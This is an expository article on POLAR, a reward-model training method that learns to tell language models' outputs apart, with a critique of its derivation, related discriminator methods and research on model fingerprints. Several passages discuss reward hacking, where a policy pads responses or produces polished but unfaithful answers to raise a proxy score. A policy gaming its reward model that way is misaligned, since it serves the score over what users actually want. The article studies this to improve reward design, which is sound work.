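# POLAR: reward models pretrained to tell language models apart

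## Reward models and the change POLAR makes

POLAR, short for Policy Discriminative Learning, is a method for training reward models, which score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning. A team from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University published it in July 2025. Most reward models learn from pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. POLAR first trains the reward model to tell whether two answers came from the same language model, which requires no human judgement, and then trains it on a fairly small set of human rankings. The trained reward model scores each new answer by comparing it with an example of the desired behaviour. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, argue that such scores generalise better to unfamiliar tasks than scores learned from preference pairs alone.

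### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and generates a response by sampling one token at a time. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. Training shifts probability from some responses to others.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) moves a language model, called the policy, towards responses that people prefer. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first fine-tune a model on example conversations so that it follows instructions. Next they collect human comparisons between responses and train a reward model on them. Finally they optimise the policy against the reward model, which stands in for the human judges because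 this step produces far more responses than people could read.

Lambert describes that last step as a loop in which the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's weights. Dou and colleagues used a common optimiser, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO compares each result with the prediction of another network, the value function. It then raises the probability of the tokens in responses that did better than predicted and lowers it for those that did worse. It also limits how far a single batch of responses can move the policy.

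With nothing but the score to guide it, the policy could drift a long way from the fluent model that training started with. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting policy and subtract a penalty for moving away from it. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

where KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another and β sets the strength of the penalty. For a single response, the term inside the KL average is the logarithm of a ratio: the probability that the current policy gives the response, divided by the probability that the frozen copy gives it. Suppose training has made some response ten times as probable as it was at the start. Its term is ln 10, about 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the response costs 0.23 points of reward. The change pays only if the reward model scores that response high enough to cover the cost.

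The penalty slows reward hacking but does not prevent it. Reward hacking means raising the score without improving what the score was meant to measure. It happens because a reward model is a proxy for human judgement, and a policy optimised against it will find places where the two differ. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) mentions a well-known tendency to favour longer responses, which a policy can exploit by padding. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes high scores for responses that look good on the surface but are unfaithful. In practice, reward hacking limits how long developers can optimise against a given reward model before the policy gets worse.

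### Turning comparisons into a score

Human judges supply verdicts of the form "A is better than B", while PPO needs a number for each response. The link between the two is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1 and equals one half at zero. Take scores of 2.0 for A and 0.5 for B. The difference is 1.5, and the formula gives a probability of 0.82 that a judge prefers A. Swapping the two scores gives 0.18. Adding 10 to both changes nothing, since, as Lambert points out, only the difference enters. A score of −3 is therefore neither good nor bad until there is another score to set beside it.

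To train a conventional reward model, developers take a language model and add a small layer, a linear head, that converts the network's internal state at the end of the text into one number. They run the model on the prompt with the preferred response and again with the rejected one, then compute the Bradley-Terry loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the judge's verdict. In the example above, the loss is 0.20 if the judge chose A and 1.70 if the judge chose B. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, which raises the preferred response's score relative to the rejected one's. The strength of the push on the score gap is proportional to the probability the model had given to the opposite verdict (0.18 in the first case, 0.82 in the second), so the pairs that the model gets wrong have the most effect. Developers usually make only one pass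 through the data, because further passes tend to cause overfitting. Once trained, the model can score a response without a second one for comparison.

### The case against preference pairs

Dou and colleagues object that the labels for this kind of training cost too much, that annotators are inconsistent, and that the resulting models generalise poorly beyond their training data.

The claim about cost is the easiest to accept in principle, since somebody has to read two responses to produce one label, but it is weaker as a comparison with rival reward models. Dou and colleagues fine-tune POLAR on about 150,000 labelled examples and say its competitors used tens of millions, with some 40 million for Skywork-Reward-8B. Yet their own description of that baseline gives its training set as 80,000 pairs, and Liu and colleagues, who built it, count 81,973. By that count, Skywork-Reward needed fewer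 labelled examples than POLAR. Liu and colleagues also report that human annotators labelled only about 14,000 of the pairs, or 17 per cent, and that GPT-4 or an existing reward model labelled the rest. WorldPM, another competitor, did use 15 million pairs, but they came from votes that forum users had already cast. Developers had therefore found ways around the cost of annotation before POLAR, but their reward models took on the tastes of a forum or the biases of another model.

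Independent work by Liu and colleagues supports the point about inconsistency. They found that public preference datasets are often noisy, with very slight differences between the two responses or contradictory labels, and that this noise can badly degrade a reward model. The Bradley-Terry formula tolerates some disagreement because it predicts a probability rather than a certain outcome, but it works less well when judges apply different standards. If one annotator rewards brevity and another thoroughness, a model that gives each response a single score can only give scores that compromise between the two. Dou and colleagues say such a model learns "absolute preferences", meaning one fixed scale of better and worse regardless of what the model's user wants.

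The complaint about generalisation matters most for POLAR, and the evidence on it is mixed. Dou and colleagues argue that conventional reward models do well mainly on data resembling their training set. Wang and colleagues trained a model on votes from the mathematics board of the question-and-answer site StackExchange and tested it on RMB, a benchmark of ranked responses to general prompts. It scored 75.0, against 76.7 for a model trained on the whole site, a surprisingly small loss given such narrow training data. They also found that on tests with deliberately flawed responses, the error fell steadily as the number of preference pairs grew. On tests of subjective preference, however, neither more data nor larger models brought a clear improvement. Wang and colleagues partly attribute this to the tests, some of which favour a particular style, such as longer responses. Reward models trained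 on enough preference pairs can evidently generalise, though less dependably on matters of taste.

For some tasks, developers don't need a learned judge. A short program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known result, or run a piece of code against a set of tests. Lambert treats reinforcement learning with such verifiable rewards as a separate training stage. This kind of checker needs no annotators, and a confident tone doesn't affect its result. Open-ended writing, however, contains very little that such a program can check. One of the prompts in InternLM's *POLAR* code repository asks for a witty, short, one-sentence summary of the first *Dune* novel. A program can count the words but has no rule for judging wit, and comparing the response with a stored answer also fails, because two excellent summaries may share hardly any words.

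Like the checkers, POLAR compares each response with a stored answer, but it uses a learned measure of closeness instead of an exact match. Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) is reinforcement learning in which a grader scores each response against a reference. According to the InternLM repository, POLAR is a way to extend RFT from checkable problems to tasks in general.

### What POLAR changes

Training has two stages. In the first, pretraining, the reward model receives three responses to the same opening text, two from one policy and one from another. One response from the matching pair serves as the reference, and the reward model must score the other above the third response. People don't need to judge the responses, because the correct ranking depends only on which policy wrote each one. The quality of the responses doesn't affect the ranking. If a weak policy wrote the reference, another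 response from that policy should score higher than a better response from a stronger policy.

Fine-tuning then trains the reward model on human rankings. Annotators rank three responses to a prompt from best to worst. The best becomes the reference, and the model learns to score the second above the third. After fine-tuning, the model takes a prompt, a reference and a candidate (the response being evaluated), and returns a number that should be higher the closer the candidate is to the reference in the ways that matter.

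In a minimal example from the InternLM repository, the prompt asks for the capital of China and the reference is "Beijing." The 7-billion-parameter POLAR model scores the candidate "Beijing." at −0.57 and "Shanghai." at −11.03. The scores can be negative because only the difference between them matters. The Bradley-Terry formula converts this difference of 10.46 into a probability above 0.9999 that "Beijing." is the better match.

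The same formula applies because POLAR keeps the Bradley-Terry loss in both stages. It keeps the linear head too. Where a conventional reward model computes r(prompt, response), POLAR computes r(prompt, reference, candidate), and the probability becomes

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(prompt, reference, A) − r(prompt, reference, B))

POLAR differs from a conventional Bradley-Terry reward model in its training data and inputs, not in its loss function. Most of its preference labels are based on which language model wrote each response, and it receives a reference response as an additional input. Either difference alone could explain an advantage. Judging a response is easier with a good answer to compare it against, however the reward model was pretrained. To separate the two effects, Dou and colleagues trained additional reward models, some without the pretraining and others without either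 the pretraining or the reference.

### Publication and the competing reward models

The paper has 22 authors, the first two being Shihan Dou and Shichun Liu. It appeared as a preprint in July 2025, the NeurIPS conference accepted it for its main track that September, and a revised version came out in January 2026. The first result in the abstract is a rise in agreement with human preferences on science and technology questions, from 54.8 to 81.0 per cent. InternLM, the language-model team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, has released reward models with 1.8 billion and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Each size comes in two versions, one already fine-tuned and one only pretrained, which developers can fine-tune on their own rankings. In the repository, InternLM credits POLAR with "significantly reducing reward hacking" but gives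 no measurement to support this. Nearly all published figures on the method come from the team that built it.

Dou and colleagues compare POLAR with three families of reward models, all from 2024 or the first half of 2025. One is InternLM's own earlier InternLM2-Reward, which has versions with 7 and 20 billion parameters. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes it as a conditional reward model, meaning that an instruction in its input sets the standard it judges by, and says it was trained on up to 2.4 million preference pairs from people and AI systems. Its ranking loss gives harder pairs more weight, so it departs further from the plain Bradley-Terry loss than POLAR's does.

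Skywork AI, part of the Chinese company Kunlun, released Skywork-Reward in versions with 8 and 27 billion parameters. Its developers focused on selecting data, cutting about 378,000 pairs down to roughly 80,000. They also tried several alternatives to the Bradley-Terry loss, but the plain version consistently did best. In October 2024 the larger model ranked first on RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models.

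WorldPM-72B, by far the largest of the three at 72 billion parameters, comes from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University. Three of its Fudan authors, Tao Gui, Qi Zhang and Xuanjing Huang, also co-wrote the POLAR paper. Wang and colleagues trained WorldPM on about 15 million pairs of StackExchange answers, treating the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. The version in the POLAR comparison was further fine-tuned on 100,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Dou and colleagues describe the methods that POLAR outperforms as "non-pre-trained", which is inaccurate for WorldPM. It had a large pretraining stage of its own, based on human votes rather than the identity of each text's author, which makes it the most informative of the three to compare with POLAR, despite the tenfold difference in size.

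## The argument that reward measures distance from a target policy

Dou and colleagues justify POLAR's design with a short derivation that starts from the usual RLHF objective and ends with a reward model that compares two policies. The early steps are standard mathematics and show that choosing a reward amounts to choosing a target policy. The later steps don't follow from them, and the derivation doesn't prove that comparing two sampled responses measures the distance between the policies that generated them.

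### From the training objective to a log-ratio

Write x for a prompt, τ for a response, and π(τ | x) for the probability that a policy π gives that response. Let π_init be the policy at the start of training, r(x, τ) the reward, and β, as before, the strength of the KL penalty. In these symbols the RLHF objective (equation 2 in the paper) is to maximise

E[r(x, τ)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_init)

where E is the average over responses that π itself writes. For any fixed reward this objective has an exact solution (equation 3):

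π_target(τ | x) = π_init(τ | x) × exp(r(x, τ) / β) / Z(x)

The best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Z(x), the partition function, is the sum of these products over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this policy is the best one, substitute the formula back into the objective, which becomes

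E[r(x, τ)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_init) = β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π_target)

The term with Z(x) is the same for every π. KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so only π_target reaches the maximum.

Taking logarithms of the solution and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two policies (equation 4):

r(x, τ) = β log [π_target(τ | x) / π_init(τ | x)] + β log Z(x)

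In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) credit the exact solution to earlier work and use the inversion to train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also presents the inversion as the method's key idea.

Suppose the prompt asks for a witty one-sentence summary of *Dune* and the policy can write only three responses: a dull one, a competent one and a witty one. Their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and β is 1.

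| Response | Initial probability | Reward | Initial probability × e^reward | Target probability | ln(target / initial) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | −0.77 |
| Competent | 0.30 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Witty | 0.10 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.34 | 1.23 |

The fourth column adds up to 2.15, which is Z, and the logarithm of Z is 0.77. Adding 0.77 to each number in the last column gives back the rewards 0, 1 and 2. Without that addition, the ranking of the responses and the gaps between them are still right, but every value is 0.77 too low. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards differing only by an amount that depends on the prompt lead to the same optimal policy, so Dou and colleagues can safely drop the Z term.

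The inversion also works in the other direction. For any target policy, if both it and the initial policy give every response nonzero probability, their log-ratio is a reward whose optimum is the target policy. A developer who can describe the wanted behaviour only as a policy has therefore still specified a reward, and this is the sound part of the case for POLAR.

Computing that reward, however, requires two probabilities for every response. Direct Preference Optimization can get both, because the model in training and a frozen copy of its starting point can each be used to compute the probability of any text. POLAR's reward model doesn't receive any probabilities.

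### From the log-ratio to a comparison of two responses

Dou and colleagues next average the log-ratio over responses drawn from the target policy. By definition, the result is β × KL(π_target ‖ π_init), a distance between the two policies (equation 5). They say this distance falls to zero when the sampling distribution matches the optimal one, and give this as their reason for replacing reward prediction with a measure of distance.

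But both policies in that expression are fixed before training begins, so in the *Dune* example the divergence stays at 0.30 however training goes. The average over responses from the policy in training does change. It starts at −0.27, when that policy equals π_init, and reaches 0.30 when it equals the target, crossing zero at a point of no special interest. A larger divergence in equation 5 also means a higher expected reward, whereas a penalty for distance should lower it.

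The objective rewritten above, average reward minus the KL penalty, equals a constant minus β × KL(π ‖ π_target). That divergence shrinks to zero as the policy in training approaches the target, so reinforcement learning with a KL penalty does minimise a distance to a target policy. However, the whole objective measures this distance, not the reward model's output.

Perhaps π_init should be read more generously as the current policy, since Dou and colleagues say that responses from the policy in training stand in for π_init. The divergence then falls to zero as intended. But the reward becomes the log of the ratio of the target policy's probability to the current policy's, which changes with every update, and a reward model with fixed weights cannot reproduce those changes.

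The last step replaces r(x, τ), which scores one response, with r(τ, τ* | x), which compares a candidate τ with a reference τ* sampled from the target. Averaging this reward over samples from both policies gives what the paper calls D, the difference between the policies (equation 6). This step has three problems.

D has the wrong sign. According to the sentence after the equation, a smaller difference produces a larger reward, but D is defined as the average reward, so a larger reward makes D larger. The pretraining loss pushes up the scores of pairs from the same policy, so the score measures similarity, and D needs a minus sign. Even then D isn't a divergence. A divergence must be zero for identical policies, but the Bradley-Terry loss fixes only the differences between scores, so it doesn't make D zero in that case.

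POLAR's reward also leaves out the initial policy. The log-ratio divides by π_init, so the correct reward for reaching a given target depends on which language model training starts from. POLAR gives the same score whichever model is being trained. This would matter even if the reward model could estimate the target's probabilities perfectly. In the *Dune* example, if the reward for each response were only the logarithm of its target probability, training with β at 1 would settle on probabilities of 0.53, 0.36 and 0.11 for the dull, competent and witty summaries, barely different from the initial 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10.

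A reference is also only one sample from the target policy's distribution. The target policy in the example writes the dull summary 28 per cent of the time. When that summary is the reference, any sensible measure of similarity ranks a dull candidate above a witty one, whereas the log-ratio always ranks the witty one highest. Averaging over many references doesn't fully fix this. The simplest similarity score is 1 if the two summaries are the same and 0 if they differ. With that score, a policy that copies the target exactly averages 0.34, but one that always writes the competent summary averages 0.38, so it counts as closer to the target than a perfect copy does. Any fixed score has the same problem. Its average is a weighted sum of the scores of individual responses, so putting all the probability on the highest-scoring response maximises it. The KL penalty restores some variety, but it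 does so by pulling the policy back towards its starting point, not towards the target.

The step from the log-ratio to a pairwise score is best read as an analogy. Both are higher when a policy is closer to a target, and both are defined only up to an additive constant. The pretraining loss does lead to a specific score, which is also a log-ratio, but of different probabilities from those in this derivation. Whether that score is a good training signal has to be judged from the loss and from experiments.

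### The argument that every criterion has an opposite

Dou and colleagues give another reason for pretraining on policy identity. A criterion p that ranks a set of responses from best to worst often has, they write, a complementary criterion ¬p ("not p") that ranks them in reverse. Listing every criterion is then computationally infeasible and, in their view, theoretically ill-posed, so they argue that pretraining should be "criterion-agnostic" and leave human standards to fine-tuning.

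Part of this argument is clearly correct. One fixed score per response can't reflect opposite preferences, such as those of the annotators who disagree about brevity. A reward model with a reference can, because it can rank the same candidates differently for different references. It should rank the terse candidate higher when the reference is terse and lower when the reference is expansive.

The argument shows that a reward model needs information about the criterion. A reference can supply it, and so can a written instruction, which InternLM's earlier reward model used. Neither requires anyone to list all possible criteria, just as a translation system doesn't require a list of all possible sentences. The existence of opposite criteria therefore counts against a single fixed scale, but it gives no particular reason to train on which model wrote which response.

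Opposite preferences also don't deserve equal weight merely because both exist. Many people want short answers and many want long ones, but hardly anyone wants a false answer to a factual question. A reward model that begins with some preference for true statements is better prepared for most tasks, and strict neutrality would give up that advantage. Dou and colleagues would presumably reply that a little fine-tuning restores such preferences, which is an empirical claim.

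Policy discrimination doesn't treat terse responses as better than expansive ones, or true responses as better than false ones. But the choice of models in the policy pool implicitly affects which features count, because training rewards detecting whatever separates those models. If they differ mainly in formatting and favourite phrases, training strongly pushes the reward model to detect those differences. If nearly all of them answer a certain kind of question correctly, correctness on such questions does little to tell them apart, so the push to detect it is weak. Yet a developer may care a great deal about correctness and not at all about formatting or phrasing.

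### Discriminators that learn alongside the policy

The idea of training a network to tell policies apart and using its output as a reward predates POLAR. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) applied it to control problems such as making a simulated body walk. The learner has recordings of an expert's behaviour but no reward. It consists of a policy and a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability D that a given situation and action came from the learner rather than the expert.

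Each round of training has three stages. The current policy generates new behaviour. The discriminator then takes a learning step on this behaviour and the expert's. Finally, the policy takes a step that lowers log D, which moves it towards actions that the discriminator classifies as the expert's.

Here the link to distance is a theorem. Ho and Ermon consider the quantity

max over D of { E_learner[log D] + E_expert[log(1 − D)] }

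which is the best result that any discriminator can achieve at telling the two apart. They show that, up to a constant, it equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the learner's and the expert's behaviour. To compute that divergence, take the midpoint of the two distributions and add up the KL divergence from each one to it. The result is zero only if the two are identical. In the *Dune* example, with π_init as the learner and π_target as the expert, the best discriminator gives D values of 0.68, 0.44 and 0.23 to the dull, competent and witty summaries, and the divergence comes to 0.14. Once the policy matches the target, the best discriminator can only answer 0.5 to everything and the divergence is zero.

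The distance comes from the maximum, over all discriminators, of an average over both policies, so a single output D for a single response does not measure it. *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (2019) adds that the discriminator must have infinite capacity, so a real network only approximates the divergence. The approximation was still useful. On the harder simulated bodies, the method almost always reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance. On a humanoid, it matched the expert with every amount of data tested, while supervised copying of the expert's actions never exceeded 60 per cent.

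However, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) point out in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that when training reaches its optimum, the discriminator outputs 0.5 for every situation and action, which makes it unsuitable as a reward for training anything else. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022) add in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* that the discriminator keeps learning to recognise the latest policy and tends to forget earlier ones. By the end of training, it may be unable to tell the expert from a beginner, and it would then give wrong rewards from the start to a new policy with random weights.

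Each group proposes a remedy. Fu and colleagues build the policy's own action probability into the discriminator's formula:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(action | situation))

In this version, D is the probability that the action is the expert's. Since the formula already accounts for the current policy, the learned part f doesn't have to change whenever the policy does. They also add structure inside f and prove that one part of it recovers the true reward up to a constant if the environment is deterministic and the reward depends only on the situation. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), when they disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged ant, the policy trained by Ho and Ermon's method failed, but an agent could learn to crawl using the recovered reward. So a discriminator can yield a lasting reward, but the proof again requires the policy's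 probabilities, which POLAR's reward model doesn't have.

Luo and colleagues instead keep the discriminators from earlier in training and combine them into an ensemble, so that at least one still recognises each stage of the policy's progress. This is close to POLAR's training on many policies, but the ensemble covers only successive versions of one policy as it learns to imitate one expert.

Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *DIRECT*, whose method is called Discriminative Reward Co-Training, do without an expert. The agent stores its own most successful attempts in a buffer, and the discriminator learns to tell these from its current behaviour. The policy's reward is then

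χ × (discriminator's output) + (1 − χ) × (environment's reward)

where χ, between 0 and 1, sets the mixture. The approach helps most when the environment gives feedback only at the end of an attempt. In a small grid world where the agent had to reach a goal without touching lava, all the policies trained with it under such feedback came close to the best route within 650,000 steps, even with χ at 1. About half of those trained with ordinary PPO reached the goal. When every step earned immediate feedback, PPO learned faster. No method coped at once when the lava moved, although this one adapted best with further training.

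This scheme still uses the environment's reward when χ is 1, because that reward determines which attempts enter the buffer. Rewarding resemblance to a target is worthwhile only if something else has picked a good target. In POLAR, whoever supplies the reference picks the target. Dou and colleagues say that these two methods imitate an expert or past successes on a single task, while POLAR learns from a large unsupervised dataset. That is accurate for pretraining, but when POLAR is used, each reference is itself a demonstration.

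### Training the discriminator once

POLAR trains one discriminator on pairs from the whole policy pool and then freezes it. The input, rather than the weights, specifies the target policy, so the same network can serve a new task given a reference, without another round of adversarial training. Learning from weak and strong policies together should also reduce the forgetting that Luo and colleagues describe, since the network never specialises in the latest policy. The discriminator's output doesn't decay to 0.5, because no policy is adapting to it during pretraining.

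The theorem no longer applies once the discriminator is frozen. Ho and Ermon's distance is a maximum over discriminators for a given pair of policies, so it has to be recomputed whenever either policy changes. With a frozen discriminator, the same formula gives only a lower bound on that distance, which can be far too low if the policy in training comes to differ from the target in ways the discriminator never learned to detect.

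Freezing the discriminator also changes the policy that training produces. In the *Dune* example, the best discriminator at the start scores the witty summary as the most typical of the target. A policy trained against those frozen scores, with no KL penalty, ends up writing the witty summary every time, though the target writes it only 34 per cent of the time. Refitting the discriminator would correct this. Once the policy writes only the witty summary, D for that summary rises from 0.23 to 0.74, which pushes the policy back towards the other two. Altmann and colleagues also need this kind of correction because their buffer keeps improving, and a discriminator that stopped changing too early would keep rewarding the policy for copying mediocre attempts.

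Overshooting the target is sometimes desirable. Someone who wants witty summaries would rather get one every time than match a target policy that produces them 34 per cent of the time. A frozen score can therefore be more useful than a true distance when the features it favours make a response good. But the policy also overshoots on favoured features that don't, because no discriminator is refitted to stop it, which leaves a frozen grader open to reward hacking.

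## Pretraining on which model wrote which answer

POLAR's discriminator stays fixed during reinforcement learning, so the differences it can detect depend heavily on the text it was trained on. Dou and colleagues generated that text by running 184 language models on shared prompts.

### Generating the responses

Each example starts with a document from a corpus of the kind used to pretrain language models. Dou and colleagues take an opening of random length, between 1 and 1,024 tokens, as the prompt. They then draw two different policies, A and B, from the policy pool. Policy A continues the prompt twice, to produce the reference and the matching candidate, and policy B continues it once.

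The length of the prompt affects which cues the reward model can use. After a thousand tokens about soil chemistry, all three continuations will probably stay on that subject, and the useful differences are in what each one adds. If the prompt is a single token such as "The", even A's two continuations are likely to be about unrelated subjects, so they can resemble each other only in general traits such as fluency, formatting or sentence length.

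Dou and colleagues sample every response at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A lower temperature favours the most likely tokens, and a higher one flattens the distribution. They found that low temperatures gave too little contrast between responses, perhaps because models trained on similar data often agree on the most likely continuation. High temperatures introduced biases that made the responses less typical of their policies. They also exclude unlikely tokens, so POLAR learns to recognise each policy without its rarest choices. A top-k of 50 limits the model to its 50 most likely tokens at each step, and a top-p of 0.9 limits it to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90 per cent.

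Some policies got stuck in loops, repeating the same passage. Dou and colleagues shortened the repetitions but left enough to show the tendency, because looping is characteristic of certain policies. If the reference loops, a candidate that also loops should usually score higher. Dou and colleagues also capped responses at 4,096 tokens and trimmed incomplete endings.

### The policy pool

The pool contains 53 base models, which have learned only to continue text, and 53 chat models, which have had further training to follow instructions. The other 78 policies are checkpoints of InternLM3-8B-base, copies of its weights saved at intermediate points in training. The published models come from the Llama, Qwen, Yi, ChatGLM, DeepSeek, Gemma and InternLM families and range from half a billion to 72 billion parameters. Dou and colleagues say they chose policies for the variety of their pretraining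 data and responses.

The 184 policies are less varied than they might seem. InternLM accounts for 88 of the 131 policies that continue raw text (67 per cent), counting the checkpoints and ten of the 53 published base models. Qwen supplies another 22. If every policy is equally likely to be drawn, about 35 per cent of the raw-text examples compare two checkpoints from the same training run.

Those comparisons may still be useful. Two checkpoints of one model share an architecture and a training corpus, so they should share many habits. An early checkpoint and a late one probably differ more in competence than in habits, for example in how well they stay on topic or how many facts they get right. Neighbouring checkpoints may hardly differ, in which case the label is nearly random.

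Base models and checkpoints produced 3.56 trillion of the 3.60 trillion pretraining tokens by continuing raw text. Chat models produced the remaining 0.04 trillion by responding to prompts from instruction datasets. About 99 per cent of the data is therefore continuations of raw text, whereas the finished reward model has to judge answers to instructions. The other 1 per cent is still 40 billion tokens, enough to expose the reward model to many chat responses. But most of what it learns about differences between policies comes from text that doesn't answer a question, so it has no correct answers to recognise there.

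### The network and its loss

The reward model is a transformer with the same design as the language model InternLM2.5. Dou and colleagues start from InternLM2.5's pretrained weights, so the reward model can already model language before it learns to tell policies apart. They then train it for one pass through the new data.

Special tokens join the prompt, reference and candidate into a single input sequence, and the linear head computes the score at one of these tokens, the reward token. POLAR's network reads both responses together, so it can compare them in finer detail than an embedding model can. An embedding model converts each text separately into a list of numbers, and a simple formula then compares the two lists. POLAR's network can compare a particular sentence in the candidate with a particular sentence in the reference, although the architecture doesn't force it to.

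Write τ_A1 and τ_A2 for the two responses from policy A, and τ_B1 for the one from policy B. The pretraining loss (equation 7 in the paper) is

−E[ log sigmoid( r(x, τ_A1, τ_A2) − r(x, τ_A1, τ_B1) ) ]

where E is the average over prompts, pairs of policies and their responses. Both scores use the same prompt x and the same reference τ_A1, so only the candidate changes. A reward model that gives every candidate the same score has a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as A's second response pulls ahead of B's.

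### What a perfect discriminator would output

The loss determines what score the reward model would give if it had unlimited capacity and data. Fix a prompt and a reference, and define two probabilities for any candidate c:

S(c) = probability that the policy behind the reference writes c

D(c) = probability that a different policy from the pool writes c

The input doesn't name the policy that wrote the reference, so S(c) is an average over the whole pool, with more weight on the policies more likely to have written the reference.

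Now take two candidates, a and b, one from the reference's policy and one from a different policy, in unknown order. If the two are independent once the reference is known, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a is the match:

S(a) × D(b) / (S(b) × D(a))

The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the difference between the two scores equals the logarithm of these odds. That logarithm splits into one part for a and another for b, so the ideal score is

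r(x, reference, c) = log [S(c) / D(c)]

plus any amount that depends only on the prompt and the reference. This is the log-ratio that pretraining actually aims at. The RLHF log-ratio divides the target policy's probability by the initial policy's, whereas this one divides by the average probability under other members of the pool. A response scores well if it is typical of whichever policies could have written the reference and unusual for the rest.

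Suppose the pool has two policies and the prompt asks for the capital of France. Policy A writes "Paris" with probability 0.9 and "Paris." with probability 0.1. Policy B has the opposite habit. If the reference is "Paris", then A wrote it with probability 0.9, and

S("Paris") = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

D("Paris") = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

The ideal score for "Paris" is ln(0.82 / 0.18), or +1.52. For "Paris." the two probabilities swap, so the score is −1.52. Both answers are correct, and their scores differ only because of the full stop.

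The independence assumption is only approximate in a pool this small, because if A wrote the match, B must have written the other candidate. Accounting for this reduces the gap that minimises the loss from 3.03 to 2.09 but doesn't change the ranking. The correction matters less in a large pool, where ruling out one policy barely changes the mixture of the others. Even the best possible scores leave an average loss of 0.41 in this example, because each policy sometimes writes the answer the other usually writes.

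A wrong answer can score higher than a right one. Suppose each policy writes "Lyon" 1 per cent of the time, and its most common answer 1 percentage point less often. "Lyon" is equally likely under both policies, so S and D are equal and its score is 0. "Paris.", which is correct but typical of the other policy, still scores about −1.5. The score does not penalise an error that all policies make equally often, because the error gives no information about which policy wrote the response.

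Correctness does affect the score when policies differ in how often they are right. Suppose A answers a harder question correctly 90 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent, and their responses differ in no other way. If the reference is correct, a correct candidate scores +0.51 and a wrong one −0.79. If the reference is wrong, a wrong candidate scores +1.27 and a correct one −0.79. Pretraining can therefore teach the reward model to detect whether two answers agree in substance, but the loss doesn't distinguish that from agreement in style.

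### What distinguishes one model's text from another's

How much the score reflects style therefore depends on how real language models differ. Researchers have studied these differences by training classifiers to identify which model wrote a text. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) describes the clues as "intrinsic and unintended regularities", in contrast to watermarks, which developers insert on purpose.

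Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 responses from each of several models and fine-tuned a text-embedding model to identify the source. On responses held back from training, it picked the correct model out of five chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 97.1 per cent of the time. In another test, with text similar to POLAR's main data, four base models continued web text, and the classifier was right 87.3 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

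They then altered the text and trained new classifiers on the result, to find out where the information lay.

| Text given to the classifier | Five chat models (chance 20%) | Four base models (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 87.3% |
| Without punctuation and other special characters | 95.1% | 75.4% |
| The same, with the words shuffled | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% | 71.7% |
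| Summarised by another model | 58.1% | 44.7% |
| Formatting marks only | 73.1% | 38.5% |

Shuffling the words destroys every argument and most statements of fact, yet the classifier still identified the base models 68.3 per cent of the time. Word choice alone therefore reveals a lot about which model wrote a text. Even "the" and "and" helped, because Claude used them much less often than the other chat models. Removing punctuation and other special characters lowered accuracy by 12 points for base models and 2 points for chat models.

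Sun and colleagues' conclusion from the paraphrasing test, that meaning matters more than exact wording, seems too strong. A paraphrase changes the words but largely keeps the order of the points, the length and the level of detail, which are also habits of presentation. Summaries remove more of these habits, and accuracy on summaries fell by 39 points for chat models and 43 for base models. Accuracy stayed above chance, so some difference in content remained.

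Base models can be identified partly by how their developers cleaned the training data. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, gave six base models of about 7 billion parameters the first 50 characters of web pages to continue. With a million samples from each model, their best classifier was 85.0 per cent accurate, against 16.7 per cent for guessing. A simpler classifier that only counted word pieces reached 49.2 per cent. To identify Sarashina2, a Japanese-developed model, the simpler classifier relied on strings of X's, which often replace e-mail addresses and telephone numbers removed from documents. Training a reward model to discriminate between policies encourages it to learn such clues.

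Suzuki and colleagues also trained their own models on identical data to remove one cause of difference at a time. Three 1-billion-parameter models differed only in their random seed, which set their initial weights and the order of their training data. Their benchmark scores were nearly the same, so ability could explain almost none of the difference between their texts. A classifier still identified the source of a text 46.1 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing.

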